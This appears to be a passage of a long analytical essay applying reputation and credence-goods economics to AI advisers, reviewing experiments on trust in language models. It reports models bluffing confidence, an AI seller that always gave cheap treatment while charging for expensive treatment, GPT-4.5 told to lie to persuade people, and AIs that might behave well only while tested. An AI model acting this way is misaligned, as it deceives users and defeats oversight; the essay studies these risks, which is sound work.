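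The listener can do better if she knows what a hostile adviser would want. Suppose she asks which product to buy, a sponsor's product is the better choice half the time, and all the lies favour the sponsor. If she tracks how often the advice and the mistakes favour the sponsor, as well as the number of mistakes, she needs only about 90 checked answers. This works only when she can guess the agenda in advance, which is easier with an advertiser than with an AI whose aims nobody knows.

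*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) presents a model of this kind for AI agents. A user has a series of tasks. For each one, an AI agent says whether it is confident of succeeding, and the user either pays it a fee to try or does the work herself. She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether its ability is high or low. A strategic agent wants to collect as many fees as it can, and it is paid whether or not it succeeds.

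Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting by strategic agents cannot be an equilibrium in the two-round version they analysed. If the user expected honesty from everyone, she would blame every failure on bad luck at a task the agent had good reason to attempt. Failure would then give her no evidence about the agent's honesty, so a strategic agent could safely claim confidence on tasks it expected to fail.

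They also found that an agent can protect its reputation by reporting low confidence when it expects to fail. The user sees how well the agent performs only on tasks she hands over, so if she doesn't give it the task, she won't see it fail. In their model, an agent will do this even with tasks it would probably succeed at, but only if the user already thinks that honest agents are a minority. An assistant that told people to see a professional whenever it might be wrong would build a better record than its ability warranted, though this would often be good advice.

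Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told it the true probability of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculated that such reporting would destroy 68% of the user's potential benefit from delegating. Most of that loss came from information missing from the reports, so even a user who understood exactly what the agent was doing could not have recovered it. The model still bluffed less than the theory predicts for an agent that only maximizes fees. It seemed to underestimate how secure its reputation was. The experiment gave the model a reason to bluff, so it is evidence of what a language model does under that incentive, but weaker evidence of how often today's assistants face one.

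People make similar adjustments. *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants could tell some lies that the other side could detect afterwards and others that they could always deny. When participants could build a reputation, they switched from detectable lies to deniable ones. A listener who counted only proven lies would therefore have overestimated how much more honest they had become. In the extreme case, nobody can ever check the advice, and q is close to zero.

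### Reputations that wear out

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that an adviser cannot hide its lies among honest mistakes forever. Imperfect monitoring means that others see only noisy signs of what a player did, as a listener does when she sees that advice was wrong without knowing why. Under those conditions, a player cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be in its interests if everyone knew its motives.

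A hostile adviser could not keep a reputation for honesty forever, roughly because it would use that reputation to lie. If the reputation lasted, listeners would eventually become almost certain that the adviser was honest, and would put nearly every bad outcome down to chance. The adviser could then lie with almost no harm to its reputation, so it would. But if it kept lying, its advice would go wrong more often than an honest adviser's, and over enough time listeners would notice the difference.

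This is only partly reassuring, because the theorem describes what happens eventually, and that can take a long time. In the example above, a listener needed six years of weekly checks to identify an adviser that lied one time in ten, and the adviser would have collected most of what it wanted well before then. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) makes a related observation about very patient players, whose behaviour in the extremely long run is a poor guide to how much they gain overall.

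The 2004 theorem also assumed that each listener deals with the adviser briefly and learns from a public record. Someone with her own assistant, however, deals with it for years, and her opinion of it is private. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps and colleagues, 2004) studies this kind of relationship and finds that reputations disappear there too.

Mathevet and colleagues modelled how a sender's honesty changes as its reputation grows. The sender, such as a health agency that issues warnings about an infectious disease, always wants the public to take precautions, while the public wants to take them only when the risk is high. The sender may be a type that follows a fixed and mostly honest policy, or it may be imitating that type for its own purposes. An imitator is more likely to tell the truth when its reputation is modest, and generally becomes more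 likely to lie as its reputation improves. Once its reputation is very high, it lies whenever that suits it, and people still follow its recommendations because they think they are almost certainly dealing with the mostly honest type. Mathevet and colleagues mention Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions as anecdotal cases of firms that relaxed their standards when they were most popular.

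A hostile AI that gains trust over years could be most dangerous when people trust it most. This is no reason to think that a highly trusted AI is more likely to be hostile.

### When honest advisers distort their advice

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that even a perfectly well-meaning adviser, not just a hostile one, can have reason to mislead. In its example, a social scientist who is not racist advises a policymaker on affirmative action. She has concluded that the policy is a bad way to address racism, but if she says so, the policymaker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on everything else. Because she wants him to listen to her in future, she may recommend a policy she thinks is wrong.

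In Morris's model, the adviser sees a noisy signal, 0 or 1, about which of two states the world is in, then reports 0 or 1. A good adviser wants the same thing as the decision maker, while a bad one always wants him to lean towards 1. Bad advisers therefore report 1 more often than good ones, so a report of 1 is suspicious even when it is true.

Suppose, for example, that an assistant's maker also sells tax software. The maker's product and a competitor's are equally likely to suit the user best, and the assistant's information about which one does is correct 75% of the time. The user thinks there is a 60% chance that the assistant is unbiased, and she believes that a biased one would always recommend its maker's product. In Morris's formula, if an unbiased assistant honestly recommends that product, her confidence that it is unbiased falls to 53% even if the advice turns out to be right,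 and to 27% if it turns out to be wrong. If the assistant recommends the competitor's product, her confidence rises to 100%, whether or not the advice was right.

Morris separates three effects of letting the decision maker learn from past advice. The discipline effect is that a bad adviser gives less biased advice in order to look good. The sorting effect is that the decision maker learns which kind of adviser he has. Both help him. The political correctness effect, which hurts him, is that a good adviser may stop giving her honest opinion. If future decisions matter enough compared with the current one, good and bad advisers both avoid the answer that would make them look biased, so their first-round advice conveys no information. The decision maker then loses the benefits of discipline and sorting as well.

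These results hold only if the bad adviser is biased in a known direction. In Sobel's theory and in Benabou and Laroque's, the bad adviser wants the listener to be wrong, so no particular answer looks suspicious and honest advisers can speak freely. An adviser who could prove afterwards what she knew would also escape the problem. An AI could sometimes do this by showing its sources, though not when its advice rests on an overall judgment.

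In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) found a case in which a long-run player's desire to look good destroys all the value of the relationship. In the usual illustration, dishonest car mechanics replace engines that need only a tune-up, so an honest mechanic avoids replacing an engine even when the car needs it. Customers realise that they may not get the repair they need, and stop coming. According to *When is Reputation Bad?*, this can happen when customers are free to stay away and anything the mechanic could do to make a visit worthwhile might also look like a sign of dishonesty. Ely and Välimäki also showed that long-run objectives on both sides can prevent the loss. Customers who visit the mechanic only once have no reason to invest in finding out whether he is honest, but regular users of an assistant do have a reason to find out whether it is.

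Companies that fear looking partisan may well push their assistants in the direction Morris describes, towards answers that no one could mistake for bias. On compulsory voting, the woman's assistant would then decline to take a side even if it had good arguments for one, so it would keep her trust but do little to persuade her.

### When reputation keeps an adviser honest

An obvious objection is that reputation usually works. People buy medicines, hire accountants and board aeroplanes without being able to judge the quality, and sellers mostly don't cheat them, because they want to stay in business. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gave the classic account of how repeat custom can enforce promises that courts don't. A firm keeps its promises when the future profit it would lose by breaking them exceeds what it would gain. In terms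 of the betrayal condition, G is too small to make betrayal worthwhile. Sobel similarly thought that credibility could justify long-term arrangements without binding contracts.

Klein and Leffler pointed out that a firm that sells at cost has no future profit to lose, so customers who want honest dealing generally have to pay more than the perfectly competitive price. The price has to be far enough above the firm's salvageable costs (those it could recover by leaving the business) that the firm would lose more in future sales than it would gain by cheating. This gives firms a reason to make investments that are worth nothing to anyone else. It also makes advertising a sign that a firm probably means to keep its promises, since the money it spends on its brand is lost if customers leave.

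An AI company's data centres are a poor guarantee of its honesty, because it could rent them to somebody else if its assistant lost all its users. The assistant's reputation is a much better guarantee. Fierce price competition between assistants would weaken the company's incentive to stay honest, and so would giving the assistant away free, unless the company earned enough from its users in some other way that depended on their trust.

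Reputation often protects users better when a company misleads more of them. If a company slants its assistant for more users, its gain and its potential loss grow in proportion, but the chance that someone exposes it also rises. Suppose each user has a one-in-a-million chance of noticing the slant and proving it publicly. The chance that at least one user exposes the company is 63% if it misleads a million users, but only 0.1% if it misleads a thousand carefully chosen ones. So reputation protects the general public better than it protects a few people whose decisions are especially valuable, such as the politician in the LessWrong essay.

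Discipline also works better when stakes are roughly constant. With the threshold at 19, an adviser whose betrayals could never bring in more than 5 will stay honest indefinitely, whatever it privately wants. Because honesty is in its own interests, the theorem of Cripps and colleagues gives no reason to expect its reputation to wear out. Most persuaders would gain too little from bad advice about tax returns or restaurants to make betrayal worthwhile. If stakes vary, the adviser stays honest until an opportunity worth more than 19 comes along, and nothing in its record shows beforehand that it will then betray the listener. The listener still benefits from good advice in the meantime, which is the discipline effect that Morris describes, and for many users such an opportunity may never come.

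All of this assumes that a listener who catches a lie will stop listening. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines what happens when the adviser is the only expert available. The strongest deterrent is never to trust the adviser again after one lie. But carrying out that threat would hurt both sides, because the listener would lose useful advice and the adviser would lose its influence. Both therefore have reason to renegotiate and start again, and the adviser can foresee this, which weakens the threat. The paper's main theorem is that when agreements have to survive such renegotiation, the listener always does worse than the best outcome she could get if her threats were fully believable.

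In the betrayal condition with r = 1 and δ = 0.95, the adviser's loss from certain detection falls from 19 to about 4.3 if trust returns after five periods instead of never. A person who can switch to another assistant tomorrow can make a believable threat to leave. Making that threat believable is harder for someone whose assistant holds two years of her tax records and medical questions, and harder still for a government office that has built its work around a single system.

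## Advice whose quality the user cannot judge

Users can leave an adviser for misleading them only if they find out, and for much of what they ask an assistant, they never find out. Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality, and advice can be classified the same way.

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, which she can judge only by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality she cannot judge even after using them. A wedding toast from a chatbot is like a search good, because the user can tell whether she likes it by reading it. A recipe is an experience good. Advice to take a daily vitamin pill is a credence good for most people, since someone who takes the pill and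 stays healthy might have stayed healthy without it.

A single answer can have some qualities the user can judge at once, some he can judge later, and some he cannot judge at all. Suppose a man asks his assistant how to get rid of mould on a bedroom wall. He can see immediately whether the instructions are clear, and within a few weeks he will know whether the mould has gone. But if the assistant tells him to install a $900 ventilation unit, he won't know whether a $10 bottle of cleaner and an open window would also have worked. He will probably remember the advice as good either way.

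*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains that economists use the term "credence good" in two slightly different ways. In one, the buyer can see whether her problem is solved but not whether she bought the right solution, as with the ventilation unit. In the other, she knows what she wants but cannot tell whether she got it, as with dolphin-friendly tuna. Both senses apply to AI. For example, someone who asks for an impartial comparison of two savings accounts cannot tell from the answer whether it was impartial.

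### The mechanic's advantage

The usual example is a car mechanic, who both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair. Suppose a car needs either a small adjustment or a new engine, and its owner has no idea which. A new engine would fix either fault, while an adjustment fixes only the small one. The mechanic can cheat in three ways:

- Overtreatment: he replaces an engine that needed only an adjustment.
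- Undertreatment: he adjusts an engine that needed replacing, and the car still doesn't work.
- Overcharging: he makes an adjustment and bills the owner for a new engine.

| | Car needed an adjustment | Car needed a new engine |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic adjusts the engine | Car works | Car doesn't work |
| Mechanic replaces the engine | Car works | Car works |

The owner drives away satisfied in three of the four cases. If she judges mechanics by whether her car works, one who replaces every engine will have a perfect record. This is another case of pooling, so working cars won't help her tell him from an honest mechanic. She has a much better chance of catching an undertreater.

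Such cheating seems common. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a US Department of Transportation survey estimating that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. It also cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations. The Swiss figure is weaker evidence, because doctors' families may also be healthier.

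An assistant is in the mechanic's position whenever it tells a user what she needs and its operator gains from what she then does. It can overtreat her by recommending a paid product when a free one would do, or undertreat her by giving a quick answer to a question that needed a careful one. Telling her it had compared 40 reviews when it had read three would be the equivalent of overcharging. An assistant trying to change her vote has nothing to bill her for, but it too can describe the problem with the voting system and then offer an opinion as the solution.

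### When honesty pays

Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that a market can keep experts honest, at no cost to anyone, under three conditions.

1. Customers are alike in how likely they are to need the expensive repair and how much they value a working car.
2. A customer who has had a diagnosis stays with that expert for the repair.
3. Either the expert is liable for repairs that don't work, or the customer can verify which repair he carried out. Verifying the repair does not mean knowing whether she needed it.

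To see how verifiability works, suppose an adjustment costs the mechanic 2 and a new engine costs him 6. If he charges 6 for an adjustment and 8 for an engine, he makes 4 on the first and 2 on the second, so he will adjust every car. If he charges 4 and 10, he makes 2 on an adjustment and 4 on an engine, so he will replace every engine. If he charges 6 and 10, he makes 4 either way and has no reason to lie. Customers who know his costs can work this out from the price list and will pay more where they expect an honest diagnosis, so he does best by choosing equal margins.

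If a mechanic is liable for returning a working car, but the customer cannot see what work he did, he will choose the cheapest repair that fixes the fault and charge her for a new engine every time. She expects this and treats the engine price as a flat fee. He always does the right repair, though he overcharges her when the car needs only an adjustment.

With neither safeguard, he always makes the cheap repair and charges for the expensive one. Customers expect this, and the market may collapse because they won't pay enough to make his work worthwhile.

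These results depend on customers knowing the expert's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption, and on experts telling the truth when they gain nothing by lying. The results also depend on customers being identical, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede is not true of any real market. When customers differ, an expert with market power may advise the most profitable ones well and sell the others too much or too little.

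The reasoning about margins applies to how AI companies make money. A company that charges a flat subscription earns the same whatever its assistant recommends, so it has little reason to oversell other firms' products. But it saves money on computing if the assistant thinks less about each answer, and users may not notice. A company that takes a commission on some purchases has unequal margins, and a user who knows this can discount the advice. Equal margins do not protect users from a foreign state that wants to influence an election, because its gain does not come from anything the user buys.

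### How little reputation helped

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested this theory on 936 students, in groups of four sellers and four buyers who traded for 16 rounds. In each round a buyer had either a big or a small problem, both equally likely, and only the seller could tell which. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems. The expensive one cost 6 and solved both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer. Sellers set their own prices, and anyone who did not trade received 1.6.

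The researchers varied whether sellers were liable, whether buyers could verify the treatment, whether buyers could choose among competing sellers, and, to test reputation, whether buyers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before. Combining the four conditions gave 16 versions of the market, six of which appear below. Undertreatment is the share of buyers with big problems who got the cheap treatment. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the group achieved.

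| Market | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 79% | 13% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 62% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | Impossible | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 75% | 84% |

Liability made by far the largest difference. Verifiability had almost no effect, contrary to the theory, partly because sellers chose equal margins only about 4% of the time. Competition cut prices and brought in more buyers, but it did not make sellers more honest in a market with no other safeguards.

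Reputation got more buyers to trade and reduced overcharging, but it did not reduce undertreatment, which hurt buyers most. Sellers' average profit per round rose from 2.69 to 3.21. Buyers earned 0.75, compared with 1.00 without reputation, though that difference could be due to chance. They would have earned 1.6 by not trading. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation may even have hurt buyers by making them "too credulous". This outcome would be good for a persuader, because buyers trusted sellers more without getting better treatment.

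The result is limited evidence about years of use. Without competition, the computer paired buyers and sellers at random, so a buyer met each seller only about four times and had a big problem in about two of those meetings. This gave buyers very little evidence for judging a seller. But when buyers could choose their sellers and return to ones they liked, undertreatment was still 64%. Everyone also knew when the game would end, which gave selfish sellers less reason to stay honest. Some sellers were honest without a selfish reason, as 27% of those in the market with no safeguards gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

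Reputation had a large effect in other experiments, which Huck, Lünser and Tyran ran on experience goods. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that this is because buyers in those experiments always detected cheating. In their own data, reputation also seemed to reduce undertreatment from 60% to 38% when buyers could verify the treatment, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Markets with AI sellers

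Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, put AI into the same kind of market, with the same costs and a single round of trade. The AI seller was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model instructed to maximise the earnings of the human it represented. With no safeguards, 66% of human buyers chose to deal with a human seller, but only 44% to 50% chose to deal with an AI. Buyers were right to be wary of the AI, which always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one, whereas most human sellers were honest. Four buyers together earned 7.4 on average from human sellers and 3.6 from an AI given only the instructions. They would have earned 6.4 by staying out of the market. When sellers were liable, people were as willing to deal with an AI as with a human.

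In one version, buyers could verify the treatment and the AI had data on 300 choices by human buyers. It set prices of 4 and 8, which gave it equal margins. Equal margins are a reasonably good sign of honesty in human sellers. Buyers relied on that sign, and 67% of them approached the AI, about the same share as approached human sellers. The AI then gave every buyer who approached it the cheap treatment, although it gained nothing by doing so.

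Erlei then let human sellers delegate to the AI and choose its objective. Sellers could tell it to maximise their own earnings, maximise the total earnings of buyer and seller, or be fair, or they could give it no objective. When buyers could not see the objective, 53% of them chose AIs that served only the seller, largely because those AIs charged less. When buyers could see it, only 11% did, and the share choosing AIs that maximised total earnings rose from 20% to 58%. Efficiency rose from 52% to 74%, and buyers' average earnings rose from 1.7 to 2.9.

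When every AI seller had to serve its owner, disclosing that objective reduced the share of buyers who traded from 70% to 56%. As a result, buyers' earnings rose from 1.2 to 2.1 and sellers' earnings fell from 1.9 to 1.1. A company with a self-interested assistant therefore has good reason to hide the assistant's objective.

Disclosure worked this well partly because the experimenter showed buyers the instruction the AI had actually received. A real company could publish one objective and train its assistant towards another, and users would have no way to tell. Disclosure also helps little if an AI has developed aims its developers don't know about, because nobody could disclose them.

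Sellers cannot build a reputation in a single round. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran 16-round markets in which copies of GPT-5.1 played both buyers and sellers. Buyers who could recognise sellers were often slightly less likely to be undertreated or overcharged, but the effects were inconsistent, and reputation did not reliably improve outcomes. The AI buyers looked mainly for low prices and ignored what the margins revealed about the sellers' incentives. This is a warning for anyone who sends an AI agent to shop for expert services. It is weaker evidence about a person who deals with the same AI for two years, which neither experiment tested.

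### How soon the user finds out

AI advice ranges from answers that a user can check in a minute to answers that nobody can ever check.

| Advice | When the outcome is known | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Minutes, when the user runs it | Security holes and rarely triggered bugs |
| Forecasts | On the date of the event | Whether 70% was the right probability, unless there are many forecasts |
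| Diet | Weeks for weight, decades for heart disease | How she would have fared on another diet |
| Careers | Years | How the job she turned down would have gone |
| Politics | Years, if ever | Whether the policy caused the result, and whether it was worth it |
| Ethics | No outcome settles it | Whether the answer was right |

These categories are rough because most answers mix them. An answer about compulsory voting might include the number of countries that fine people who don't vote and a conclusion about whether fines are fair. A user could look up the number in a minute, but she couldn't check the conclusion that way. If she finds that the number is correct, she may think better of the whole answer.

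Users also differ in what they can check. A programmer can spot a security hole that a beginner would miss. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that experts may cheat according to how much they think a customer knows, which is why it helps a passenger in a strange city to mention the route to the taxi driver. The driver has to guess from a few remarks, but an assistant with two years of a user's questions has a much better idea of what she can check, and could confine its misleading advice to everything else.

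### Reputation without checking

An adviser can still gain a reputation on subjects where nobody checks the advice, because people judge it by other things, such as whether they agree with it. Suppose a user has opinions on a hundred yes-or-no political questions, and 60% of them are correct, but she can't tell which. If she scores assistants by how often they agree with her, one that always agrees gets 100%. One that is right 90% of the time, independently of her opinions, gets only 58%, since it agrees with her on 54 questions where both are right and four where both are wrong. She would trust the first assistant much more, and she would become more confident in that judgment the longer she used both.

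People may also judge advice by how well it reads. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants read advisory paragraphs with various disclaimers and rated their trust at 3.94 out of 5 on average, with generally high trust whatever the disclaimer. The fluency of the text alone could explain this, but participants may also have had good reasons to find the content plausible.

An experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that people can find one adviser more persuasive than another without finding it more reliable. Participants rated an AI with a mixed record as more persuasive than a consistently helpful human (5.3 compared with 4.5), but as slightly less reliable (4.0 compared with 4.3). The questions in this experiment had correct answers. When a question has no correct answer, people have less evidence to weigh against an impressive argument. Experimenters can imitate this situation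 by withholding feedback.

Users who trust an AI may also check its advice less, making them less likely to discover that their trust is misplaced. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its recommendations (a correlation of 0.43), while those who trusted it less made more use of the underlying evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These are correlations, but if trust does make people check less, they will miss more of a trusted assistant's mistakes, and its record will look better than it is.

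Other people's opinions help if some of them know more than the user. A 2023 field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, which Erlei reviews, found that online ratings improved outcomes for customers in a credence-goods market, while letting customers diagnose the problem themselves did not. Ratings can expose a mechanic who leaves cars broken or charges far more than his rivals. They work less well against one who replaces every engine, needed or not, at the normal price, because his customers are satisfied too. Similarly, good reviews of an assistant's political advice would mostly show that users liked it, even if there were a million of them.

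### What could replace the user's own checks

Liability worked best in the experiments, where the experimenters made undertreatment impossible. The law can only approximate this, because a court has to establish that the advice was bad and that it caused the harm. Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain why this is hard even for repairs and medicine. A repaired car may break down a year later because the owner neglected it, and a patient cannot prove that she is still in pain.

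Liability can also distort advice. Dulleck and colleagues note that experts who can be sued for doing too little, and who cannot be sure of their diagnosis, have reason to do too much. An AI company that had to pay for every missed cancer would probably have its assistant send everyone with a mole to a doctor. It is hard to say what the damages would be for advice about compulsory voting.

Second opinions are much cheaper from AI than from mechanics. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory, experts have less reason to cheat customers who can go elsewhere after the diagnosis, but those customers have to pay for each extra diagnosis. An AI user can ask a second assistant the same question in seconds. If two assistants each mislead her on 10% of questions, independently of each other, both will mislead her on only 1%. But if they learned the same bias from similar training data, both may mislead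 her on the same 10%. And when they disagree, she learns that one is wrong but not which.

A related remedy is to separate diagnosis from sale, as many countries do by stopping doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2014) analyses contracts in which the expert's pay depends on the customer's own report of how the treatment went. When a cheap treatment fails, the customer has to wait for the expensive one. If neither side minds waiting, such contracts can always produce the best possible outcome, but they work in fewer cases the more the two sides mind. Hiring one expert to diagnose and another to treat solves the problem in the model even when they do mind waiting. A company could follow this rule by earning nothing from the products its assistant recommends. The rule cannot be applied to an assistant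 that is trying to change someone's opinion, because the advice is itself the product.

Outside auditors have an advantage over any single user because they can ask the same question thousands of times. If an assistant slightly favours a sponsor, an auditor could describe two products, swap the brand names at random, and count how often the assistant picks the sponsor's name. Because the names are assigned at random, the auditor doesn't need to know which product is better. A fair assistant would pick the sponsor about half the time. If the slanted one picks it 60% of the time, a user who asked about ten purchases would see six recommendations for the sponsor on average, but a fair assistant would produce six or more 38% of the time. Over 1,000 trials, the auditor would see about 600, which a fair assistant would almost never produce.

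A similar test could compare how an assistant treats the same argument when it comes from different parties. The test would miss a slant that appeared only for particular users, or an assistant that recognised the test and behaved well only while it lasted. Auditors with access to a company's training instructions could also check whether the company uses the objective it discloses.

Delayed outcomes can be scored if someone records the advice in advance and states it precisely enough. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. An adviser that believes the probability is q but says p expects a score of

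q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p = q, so an adviser that cares only about its score should say what it believes. One that has something to gain from a lie may accept a worse score, just as it may accept the loss of trust in the betrayal condition.

Scoring can turn some credence goods into something closer to experience goods, though not always for the individual user. A woman who takes her assistant's career advice will never know how her life would have gone otherwise. But a company with millions of users could compare how people who received different advice were doing three years later. It would then know far more than its users about whether the advice was good, and it could choose not to tell them. Scoring could also test a forecast that compulsory voting would raise turnout by ten points, but people would still have to decide for themselves whether higher turnout justified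 fining nonvoters.

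## How people adjust their trust in an AI adviser

The first premise of the reputation argument is that good service over time raises people's trust in an AI. Jones and colleagues tested this premise over a short period in four experiments. They controlled who learned the right answers, so they could compare advice that people can check with advice that they can't. A bad record made people rely on the AI much less, but only if they found out that it had been wrong. The evidence that a good record made people rely on it more is weaker, partly because most of them followed its advice from the start.

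### Four conversations and a test

Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Half the questions were about physics, and the others covered probability, logic and general knowledge. One was which way a helium balloon moves in a car that accelerates forward (the answer is forward). Intuition was little help, since students who tried the questions beforehand got only 47% right.

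The participant then had five text conversations with "an advisor", each about one of her questions, and answered that question again afterwards. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers gave it an answer to argue for and told it to build rapport, and to lie if lying helped. They warned participants that the adviser might be wrong, but didn't mention that it would be trying to persuade them. In Experiment 1 the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes.

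The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer all four times, a mixed adviser twice, and an unhelpful adviser never. Every adviser agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two, so none could gain her trust just by agreeing more often. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with her, and the researchers recorded whether she switched to its answer. Participants who got feedback learned the right answer after each conversation.

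The table gives the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
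| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

### What feedback changed

In Experiment 1, with 123 students, the AI persuaded 95% of participants on the last question if it had been right four times and 61% if it had been wrong four times. Each participant had been very unsure about that question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. The 61% is still high for an adviser with that record. For someone who starts out thinking that every level of accuracy is equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the next answer only a one in six chance of being right after four wrong answers out of four.

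The AI argued for a wrong answer in about half of these final conversations. When it had already given four true answers, it won 96% of those conversations, though only 24 participants were in this position. The result resembles Sobel's account of an adviser who builds up credibility and then uses it to deceive.

Experiment 3 made persuasion harder by having the AI always argue for the wrong answer on the last question, which was the one the participant had been most confidently right about (average confidence was 95%). With feedback and a good record, the AI talked 67% of participants out of a correct belief, compared with 21% when its record was bad.

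Without feedback, the AI's record made no detectable difference to how persuasive it was. In Experiment 2, the AI persuaded 90% of participants after four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones. In Experiment 3, the unhelpful AI was more persuasive than the helpful one (48% to 38%), though that gap could easily be due to chance. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so differences between their students might have explained the different results. Experiment 3 rules this out because the researchers randomly assigned its 420 students to receive feedback or not.

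Participants without feedback did notice some of the falsehoods. When the AI disagreed with them in the first four conversations of Experiment 3, it won the disagreement 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% if it wasn't. But they were just as willing to follow it in the fifth conversation, despite having resisted many of its false claims. In Experiment 2, participants rated the unhelpful AI as being wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but relied on it just as much. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

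Some participants in Experiment 3 had no conversations with the AI and saw only a one-line message saying that "The LLM Assistant" recommended a particular answer. With feedback, these hints persuaded 25% of participants after a good record and 6% after a bad one. So a good record can help an adviser that offers no reasons and makes no attempt at rapport. People may simply learn that its answers are reliable. The gap between good and bad records was larger in conversation (46 percentage points, compared with 19 for hints), but the AI was also more persuasive in conversation whatever its record, and the main statistical test showed no clear evidence that conversation increased the effect of the record.

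### Did a good record raise reliance?

A gap between helpful and unhelpful advisers could appear because the helpful adviser gained trust, or because everyone began by trusting the AI and only the unhelpful adviser lost that trust. Comparing the first and fourth conversations helps to separate these possibilities. The table covers participants who got feedback and whose adviser disagreed with them.

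| Experiment and format | Record | First | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | Helpful | 80% | 95% |
| 1, conversation | Mixed | 77% | 54% |
| 1, conversation | Unhelpful | 56% | 35% |
| 3, conversation | Helpful | 74% | 90% |
| 3, conversation | Unhelpful | 61% | 42% |
| 3, hint | Helpful | 32% | 28% |
| 3, hint | Unhelpful | 29% | 4% |

Reliance on helpful advisers rose by about 15 points in conversation, but the groups were small. In Experiment 3, neither conversation trend was statistically clear. Reliance also began so high that it could not rise much further. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained".

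Experiment 4 was designed partly to test whether trust grows as an adviser gives right answers. After four right answers, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants, compared with 83% in first conversations, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. But the comparison was biased against finding that trust grows. The adviser argued for the truth in about 80% of the first conversations, but in only about half of those that followed four right answers. When people are confident in their answers, it is generally easier to persuade them of the truth than of a falsehood.

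An exploratory reanalysis used a fairer starting point, the first conversations of participants whose adviser was going to be right half the time. Against that baseline, a good record raised GPT-5's success rate from 74% to 90%, which suggests that trust did grow. A mixed record lowered that rate from 74% to 55%, so the gain from a good record was nearly as large as the loss from a mixed one. But the evidence for the gain is fragile. It was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.098) when the researchers used all first conversations and adjusted for whether the adviser was arguing for the truth.

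The hints provide a second check, because acceptance of them started at about 30% and had plenty of room to rise. Seeing the assistant proved right did not make participants more willing to take its bare word. However, the groups were again small, and the instructions called it "an experimental AI assistant", which may have put people off.

The hints also cast some doubt on the idea that *trust* starts high. A one-line hint from the AI swayed fewer than a third of people, while a conversation swayed most of them. If trust had been high from the start, the hint should have been enough for most people, so much of the early reliance probably came from the AI's arguments.

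Some of it could also be reputation that AI had earned before the experiment began. In Experiment 4, 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 correctly guessed that their adviser was an AI. Many of them had presumably used chatbots before and found them good at this sort of question. For them, four more right answers about balloons and card games would add little to AI's reputation, even if years of good answers had added a lot. So a flat line over a few short conversations could still be part of a large rise over two years, which these experiments could not detect.

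There are other reasons to be careful about applying the results to everyday use. The participants in Experiments 1 to 3 were psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. Everyone completed the experiment in one session, and nobody earned anything for correct answers. Feedback was either immediate and authoritative or absent, whereas people using an AI assistant more often get late, ambiguous hints about whether it was right. Few people feel strongly about the questions used, unlike many political questions.

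### AI advisers and human advisers

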